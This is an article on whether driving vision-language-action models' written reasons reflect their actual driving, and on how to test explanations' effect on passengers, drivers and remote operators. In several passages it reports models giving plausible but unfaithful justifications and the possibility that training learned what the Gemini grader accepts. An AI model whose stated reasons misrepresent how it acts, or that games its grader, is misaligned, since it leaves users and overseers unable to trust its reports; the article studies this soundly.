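Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the examples from which Pinocchio learned. On 100 pieces of reasoning, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human judges 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. During reinforcement learning, the driving model earned a reward for a small trajectory error and a further reward when Pinocchio rated the pairs as consistent. Foutter and colleagues then tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training it on American ones:

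| Reward in the final training stage | Consistent on all five pairs | Trajectory error (ADE) |
|---|---|---|
| No final stage | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Trajectory accuracy | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Agreement with expert reasoning, scored by an AI judge | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Trajectory accuracy and Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

The paper's headline gains of 4% and 18% are in percentage points, from 57.5% and 43.4% to 61.4%. The improvement came from the two checks that involve the trajectory. The AI judge did better on the first two pairs, which concern how well the text describes and uses the scene. Gemini also scored the final test, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what Gemini accepts.

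Foutter and colleagues argue that consistency is necessary for fidelity but not sufficient. If a model plans its path from the manoeuvre alone, picks the manoeuvre from the justification alone, and so on back to the images, a perfect checker should find each step consistent with the one before. But a model can also write five consistent items while computing its path from the images in some other way.

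For example, on the street with a vehicle ahead, a model could describe the pedestrian, cite the pedestrian as its justification, select "yield" and brake. It would pass all five checks even if its planner had responded only to the vehicle ahead.

The "necessary" half of the argument also holds only if the checker would regard every step the model takes as sensible. A model that brakes for a person painted on a van, and gives that as its reason, would fail the first check even though its explanation has high fidelity.

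In a harder test, Foutter and colleagues added hazards such as a fire or a falling cyclist to 66 German scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio gave an appropriate reason and a matching path in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. They call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the percentages correspond to five scenes and three. The Pinocchio-trained model produced an appropriate path in about 21 scenes, so in most of those its stated reason didn't account for the path.

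### How training can separate reasons from driving

Developers often ask a larger AI model to write the reasons from which a driving VLA learns, and show it the path the human driver went on to take. The larger model can then work backwards from the answer. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, measured the effect in 100 scenes with hard braking, stops or sharp turns. One AI model explained each scene twice from identical instructions, except that one version included ten points of the recorded future path. Two people rated the results without knowing which was which:

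| | Future path hidden | Future path shown |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with a serious invention | 29% | 50% |
| Preferred when compared side by side | 60.5% | 24% |

The raters judged the remaining 15.5% of comparisons to be ties. In one case, the model that had seen the future path invented a sign requiring a turn. Huang and colleagues chose scenes in which the future was hard to guess from the car's current motion, so seeing the future path may distort explanations less in ordinary driving. Nearly a third of explanations still contained a serious invention when the path was hidden.

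Hindsight can weaken fidelity even when it adds no false facts. If annotators write reasons to fit the path, the reasons and paths always agree in the training data, and the driving model can learn to produce each from the images separately. NVIDIA prevents some errors in Alpamayo-R1 by requiring that reasons cite only evidence from before the decision. But an annotator who knows that the car stopped can still search that evidence for the best explanation for stopping.

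Huang and colleagues instead make the model commit to a decision before it receives any possible paths, and then choose the path that fits that decision. With the same reward for a correct choice, this order raised one model's accuracy from 61.1% to 76.4% on 500 difficult scenes.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) proposed the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis, which holds that current training makes reasoning a by-product of planning. They built a dataset of about 50,000 driving samples and trained versions of the same models with different information removed. Removing the written reasoning made little difference to planning scores, but removing the car's speed, past positions and navigation goal reduced them sharply. One version with neither images nor reasoning planned at least as well as the full model. Reinforcement learning did not restore a substantial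 link between reasoning and planning.

A model that can plan without images is relying on a car usually continuing as it was going. That is useful information, but it can't reveal a pedestrian behind a van. Song and colleagues therefore propose slightly changing the recorded speed or past positions and measuring how far the planning score falls, a quick test that needs no further training. A large fall suggests that the model depends on those numbers more than on the scene.

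Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models shows whether reasoning improves planning, not whether one finished model's path depends on its text. Their own results fit the hypothesis well for ORION and fairly well for AutoVLA, but less well for Alpamayo-1.5, whose path does respond to the text's meaning. Hindsight may also have influenced Song and colleagues' result, because GPT-4.1 saw the future path when it wrote the reasons in their dataset. Their models may therefore have had little to gain from following those reasons.

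### Better driving is a separate claim

Developers of these models can reasonably argue that reasoning improves driving. Among the reasoning models whose results Tang and colleagues list, AutoDrive-R², which criticises and revises its own reasoning, had an average position error of 0.19 m on one standard test, compared with 1.45 m for the model it was built from. A model that writes about pedestrians during training has to learn where they are and what they might do, which should also help it plan.

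The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because AutoDrive-R² had also received training in driving that its base model lacked. Even if the whole gain came from reasoning, the text might have helped only during training, by improving the internal values from which the model plans. The text it writes on the road might then have no influence on its driving. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may be most useful as a temporary support in training. They cite OneVL, which replaces the written steps with a few internal values. OneVL scored 88.84 on a planning test, compared with 88.29 for a version that wrote out its reasoning, and took less time.

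Foutter and colleagues distinguish "functional" reasoning, which improves the result, from "faithful" reasoning, which reflects how the model reached it. They compared 200 outputs from versions of Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the later version often planned better paths even where its reasoning was no better or had become worse. Faithful reasoning can still make driving worse, for example if a model misses a pedestrian, writes "the path is clear" and keeps its speed because of that sentence.

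To test whether reasoning improves driving, a developer can train two otherwise identical models, one with written reasons and one without, and count how often each stops in time for people stepping out from behind vans. To test whether the stated reasons determine the driving, the developer needs only one trained model. The developer replaces the model's stated reason, then removes the pedestrian from the scene, and measures the braking after each change.

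## Testing what explanations do to the people who receive them

An explanation can have high fidelity and still be useless to the person who receives it. Suppose a car brakes and shows its passenger a saliency map that has passed every deletion test, with a bright patch over the edge of a van. The detector did use those pixels, but the passenger doesn't know that someone is in the road. Omeiza doubts that such a map could be clear enough for a passenger or driver to act on at once.

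People can also like an explanation that has no fidelity, such as "Braking for a pedestrian" in a car that slowed only for the vehicle ahead. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, warns that such a model may justify a wrong decision with a confident but false story. A user study may not catch this. *UniDrive* (2026) presents a system that describes driving risks and reports a study in which 25 licensed drivers chose which model's explanation was better. They strongly preferred the paper's own system, and the paper takes this as evidence that people found it more reliable and useful. Such a choice measures plausibility, but it doesn't show whether anyone could use the explanation to predict or judge the driving.

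### Five outcomes to measure

| Outcome | What to measure | Weak substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Whether the person can predict the car's next action in a new scene | Asking whether the explanation was clear |
| Appropriate reliance | How often the person accepts right plans and wrong plans, counted separately | A trust score |
| Takeover performance | Reaction time and quality, such as the closest distance to the obstacle | Reaction time alone |
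| Workload | A questionnaire after the ride, plus performance on a second task | The number of messages |
| Comfort | Ratings during the ride, matched to events | One rating at the end |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

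Counting how often people agree with the machine is not enough, because they might have reached the same decision alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this point about language models. A tester can get round the problem by asking for a decision before and after the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two measures built on such pairs:

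- Relative AI-reliance is the share of people who switch to the right answer, among those who started wrong and received correct advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share who keep the right answer, among those who started right and received incorrect advice.

This suits a remote operator, who can judge a gap in traffic before and after seeing the car's explanation, but not a driver who has only seconds to take over. For drivers, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes a simulator experiment with nine takeovers per person, in which the traffic and the distracting task varied. The researchers measured both reaction time and takeover quality.

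Workload also needs its own questions. *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs* (2025) adapts NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, to Level 3 vehicles. Of its 19 questions, seven cover the takeover and 13 cover the automated driving; one covers both. Its developers tested it on only 25 people. The experiment in *TRUCE-AV* (2025) collected continuous comfort ratings and periodic trust ratings during two simulated rides of 11 to 12 minutes, so the researchers could match a drop in ratings to the event that preceded it.

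### How trust can rise while judgement gets worse

Suppose a remote operator reviews 1,000 plans from the fleet, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. In this invented example, the company adds an explanation to each plan and compares the operator's decisions:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a right plan | 90% | 95% |
| Approves a wrong plan | 40% | 70% |
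| Gap between the two | 50 points | 25 points |
| Right plans rejected | 90 | 45 |
| Wrong plans approved | 40 | 70 |
| Correct decisions in total | 870 | 885 |

The operator approves more plans and would probably report more trust. The total number of correct decisions also rises, because right plans are much more common. But the operator has become worse at telling right plans from wrong ones. The statistic d′, which measures that ability separately from readiness to approve, falls from 1.53 to 1.12.

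The explanation prevents 45 needless rejections but leads people to approve 30 more wrong plans. It is worth having only if approving a wrong plan is less than 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Rejecting a right plan might delay the car by a minute, while approving a wrong one might send it past a school bus.

A trust questionnaire can't detect any of this because it measures a general attitude, while reliance is a decision about one case. Someone may also have to use a system they distrust. It also matters what people are asked to trust. Participants in *When2Talk*, the experiment on when a car should speak, rated their trust in the vehicle's decisions about communication, which is different from trust in its driving.

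A designer cannot assume that an explanation will help. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, mostly in education, business and leisure. Interventions such as explanations improved appropriate reliance in seven, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

### Wrong explanations for identical driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested what happens when a car drives well but explains itself badly. They showed 232 people in the United States videos of simulated rides, each 10 to 30 seconds long. The average age was 23.6. Everyone watched nine scenes in three versions with identical driving. When the car slowed for a pedestrian, for example, it gave one of these explanations by voice and on the dashboard:

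- Accurate: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- Wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- Wrong action and reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

After each video, people rated the car from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on it or take control in the same situation:

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
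| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. Judging from the reported standard errors, a wrong reason lowered comfort by about 0.4 standard deviations, confidence in the driving by 0.6 and satisfaction by 1.3.

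People rated the driving lower when only the words of the explanation had changed. This surprised Kaufman and colleagues, but the lower rating could be sensible. Calling a pedestrian a cyclist would reveal a real perception error if the explanation came straight from the planner's variables, but it might reveal nothing about the driving if a separate language model wrote the explanation. A passenger can't tell which has happened, and a company can tell only if it has measured the explanation's fidelity.

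The general trust questionnaire did not detect the effect. People answered it before the first video and after the last, and two-thirds of the videos contained wrong explanations. Their trust in autonomous vehicles did not change significantly, although they felt they understood the vehicles' decisions less well.

Confidence was also 0.45 points lower when the car wrongly announced an action that would have caused a crash than when it made other wrong announcements. Kaufman and colleagues claim that people were far less comfortable in these cases too, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

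The researchers advise designers to prioritize describing the car's action correctly over giving the correct reason for it. Their experiment can't show whether this is the right priority, because no version of the explanation paired a wrong action with a correct reason. Comfort fell by 1.11 points when the reason was wrong and by a further 0.77 when the action was wrong too.

The experiment also had no version without an explanation, so it can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. Participants saw the same scene three times, which made the errors easy to spot, and most could see the pedestrian themselves. A passenger whose view is blocked can't check the explanation. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. In the running example, a wrong reason might therefore leave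 the passenger's ratings as high as a correct one would.

### Vague explanations, specific explanations and perception errors

A passenger may not need to know that the car mistook a van for a bus. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) put 39 people through three rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator. On one ride, the voice used vague terms such as "vehicle", "road user" and "traffic sign". On the other two it gave specific explanations, of which 1 of 22 was wrong on the first ride and 12 of 24 were wrong on the second. The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride, and the errors never affected its driving.

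These are the average scores on seven-point scales:

| | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Felt anxious | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Felt like taking over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Anxiety was significantly higher on the ride with many errors than on the vague ride or the ride with one error. People also felt less safe on the ride with many errors than on the ride with one. The urge to take over differed significantly only between the vague ride and the ride with many errors. All three effects were small. The published test statistics correspond to a Kendall's W (an effect size from 0 to 1) of 0.17 for anxiety, 0.10 for safety and 0.08 for the urge to take over.

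Feelings of safety on the vague ride did not differ significantly from those on either of the other rides, so the results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that vague explanations made people feel less safe. Each ride also followed a different route, so some of the differences between rides may come from the traffic and manoeuvres.

People could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. They pressed it an average of 4.9 times on the ride with many errors, 2.3 times on the vague ride and 1.6 times on the ride with one error. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to check that the car was making the right decisions. A passenger who feels obliged to supervise the car loses much of the benefit of an autonomous vehicle, so a test should measure this feeling separately from anxiety.

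### Whether to show passengers the errors

Omeiza and colleagues' results can support an argument for hiding perception errors from passengers. The car drove properly on every ride, so the extra anxiety protected no one. A passenger who hears "cyclist" when a pedestrian is crossing may worry about a mistake that did not affect the braking.

The same experiment also gives a reason not to hide perception errors. One participant felt that the vague wording showed a better understanding of the surroundings, because the explanations were correct. But "vehicle" is correct for a van, a bus or a motorbike, so if the perception model had confused half of them, this participant would have heard the same words and felt just as safe.

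The researchers designed the errors to be harmless. On a real street, a cyclist and a pedestrian move differently, and Omeiza and colleagues accept that confusing them could lead to a poor decision, as repeated misclassification did in Tempe. The ride with many errors also included a green traffic light that the software misclassified as off, which is more worrying than a van mistaken for a bus.

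A designer can keep the wording general without making it misleading. If the software is sure that someone is in the road but not whether they are on a bicycle, "Braking for someone in the road" is accurate and answers the passenger's question. But the designer should not use vague words to hide an error that changes how the car drives.

### Language models and real vehicles

A language model can give a wrong explanation when the question is misleading. In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) tested LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, on five driving scenes. It answered ordinary questions correctly but failed on misleading ones, such as "Why is the car turning to the left?" when the car was turning right. A good answer would correct the passenger's mistake.

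Passengers may accidentally ask misleading questions, especially if they can't see the road well. A test in which people only judge answers to well-formed questions would miss incorrect answers to misleading ones. Atakishiyev and colleagues had people judge answers to both kinds, and Atakishiyev describes follow-up questions about how safe and comfortable incorrect explanations made them feel. Those follow-up questions don't measure whether anyone would act on a false answer.

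Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, ran field studies with 144 participants in autonomous vehicles in real traffic. They found breathing, camera and voice measurements reliable and practical for inferring passengers' emotions. They also developed an app in which people rate their state during the ride. A company could use these methods to study explanations in real vehicles, although a change in breathing can't show whether a person understood an explanation.

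None of these studies measured how false explanations from a language model affect the decisions of people in a moving vehicle. A company that plans to let a driving VLA talk to passengers would have to run that test itself.

### Passengers without controls and drivers who must take over

For passengers with no controls, the experiments support giving short, accurate explanations and leaving out details the software is unsure of. Frequent visible errors make people uncomfortable and give a company good reason to turn the explainer off. Kaufman and colleagues advise deploying explanations when there is confidence in their accuracy, and otherwise possibly not deploying them. Over-reliance is less dangerous here because passengers aren't responsible for braking, but it can still affect whether they call support, get out, or ride again.

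Misplaced trust is riskier for a Level 3 driver. In a simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers who trusted the automation more gave less attention to monitoring. An explanation that raises trust could therefore make a later takeover worse. A wrong explanation could also direct the driver's attention to the wrong place, such as a lane closure when the danger is a cyclist on the other side.

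Some evidence favours explaining more to drivers. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) reports that explanations designed to improve situational awareness helped drivers orient themselves and judge the vehicle's behaviour. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite two further studies. Ayoub and colleagues found that drivers quickly adjusted their trust when a vehicle clearly showed its limits. Payre and colleagues found that drivers with training reacted faster in emergencies and had better-calibrated trust than those without.

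This favours telling drivers about limits that affect the next few seconds, and teaching them the rest before they drive. But neither experiment on wrong explanations measured a real takeover. Kaufman and colleagues asked participants what they would prefer, and Omeiza and colleagues asked theirs whether they had felt like taking over, so the scores can't show whether a driver would brake in time.

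### A test protocol

The test should vary the explanation and the car's plan independently, since each combination answers a different question:

| Explanation | When the car's plan is right | When the car's plan is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | How often do people intervene needlessly? | How often do they notice the fault? |
| Correct | Do they intervene less? | Do they notice it more often? |
| Wrong | Does it alarm them? | Does it talk them out of intervening? |

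The numbers below are design judgements, and a team should adjust them after a pilot.

1. Measure the explainer's fidelity first, and record its typical errors and how often they occur.
2. Assign people at random to a group with no explanations, a group with correct ones and a group in which some are wrong. Play the same alert tone to all three, so that the tone itself can't account for a difference. Don't show anyone the same scene twice.
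3. Include two kinds of wrong explanation. One should be visibly wrong, such as "cyclist" for a pedestrian. The other should be plausible, such as naming the pedestrian when the car slowed only for the vehicle ahead.
4. Give people something to decide. A driver can take over, a remote operator can reject the plan, and a passenger can ask the car to stop or call support.
5. Pause some scenes and ask what the car will do next. After the plausible false explanation, use a scene with a pedestrian and no vehicle ahead. Someone who believed the explanation will expect the car to brake.
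6. Record comfort during each ride, and workload and trust afterwards. Report them separately from reliance.
7. Repeat the test in five sessions over two weeks, with about 40 events in each. Keep the explanations correct for the first two sessions, then introduce the wrong ones. This shows whether people stop checking once the explanations have earned their trust. Remove all explanations in the last session to find out what people have learned.
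8. Use the wrong explanations in a simulator or on a closed track, and tell participants about them before they leave.

The number of participants needed depends on the smallest change that matters. If each person faces one wrong plan, a team needs about 42 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reliance from 40% to 70%. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%, it needs about 390 per group.

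Before the first session, the team should also write down how much extra reliance on wrong plans it will accept. In the invented example, a company that considered approving a wrong plan ten times as bad as rejecting a right one would have to withdraw the explanation, no matter how much the operators liked it.
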